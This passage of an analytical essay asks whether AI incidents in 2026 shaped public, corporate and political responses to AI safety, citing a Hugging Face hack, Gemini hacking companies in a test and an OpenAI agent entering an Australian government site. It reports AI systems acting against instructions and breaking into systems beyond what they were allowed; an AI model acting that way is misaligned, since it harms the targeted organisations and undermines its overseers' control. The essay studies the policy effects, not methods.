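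Claude Mythos Preview had become known in April for the same skill, breaking into software. Officials who heard about Mythos told banks to repair their systems. Senators who heard about the Hugging Face hack asked whether companies could control their own models, which is much closer to the concerns of AI safety. Since the skill was similar, the reactions probably differed because of the story. People who hear about a capable tool think about better security, but when they hear that an AI acted against instructions, they ask who is in charge of it.

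Companies also changed their behaviour. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on* (2026) records that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and later delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. A demonstration of capability usually leads a company to speed up instead, because it wants to sell the product.

The case for incidents still has gaps. Other AI companies used the publicity for their own purposes, and within days of the news, Nvidia and many others signed a letter asking the American government not to ban models that anyone can download. Some critics of the industry blamed ordinary security lapses at the AI companies, and anyone who accepts that explanation can ask for better security without worrying about rogue AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* warns safety advocates not to rely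 on disasters to persuade people. A commenter on the "swarm" post added that proof of AI's danger can also make it seem more important to build it first.

It is unclear whether two developments in October were part of the response. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that an American body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control over models, and ordered work on an incident-reporting system. Such a system is the kind of measure the hack might have prompted. In the same month, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described a surge of spending on candidates, but congressional elections were three weeks away, so some of that money would have arrived without the hack.

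Incidents also depend on capability, since a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. But the delays in disclosure make it possible to separate the effects of the two. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google confirmed it only months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics site on 18 June, weeks before the Hugging Face news, and the prime minister later complained about how long OpenAI had taken to reveal it. The capability existed on those dates, but nobody outside could respond to it. If hearings, grants and job applications cluster after the disclosures and not after the release of the models involved, incidents should be added to the five factors. The next Pew poll will also test this, because the most recent one ended about three weeks before the public heard of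 the Hugging Face hack.
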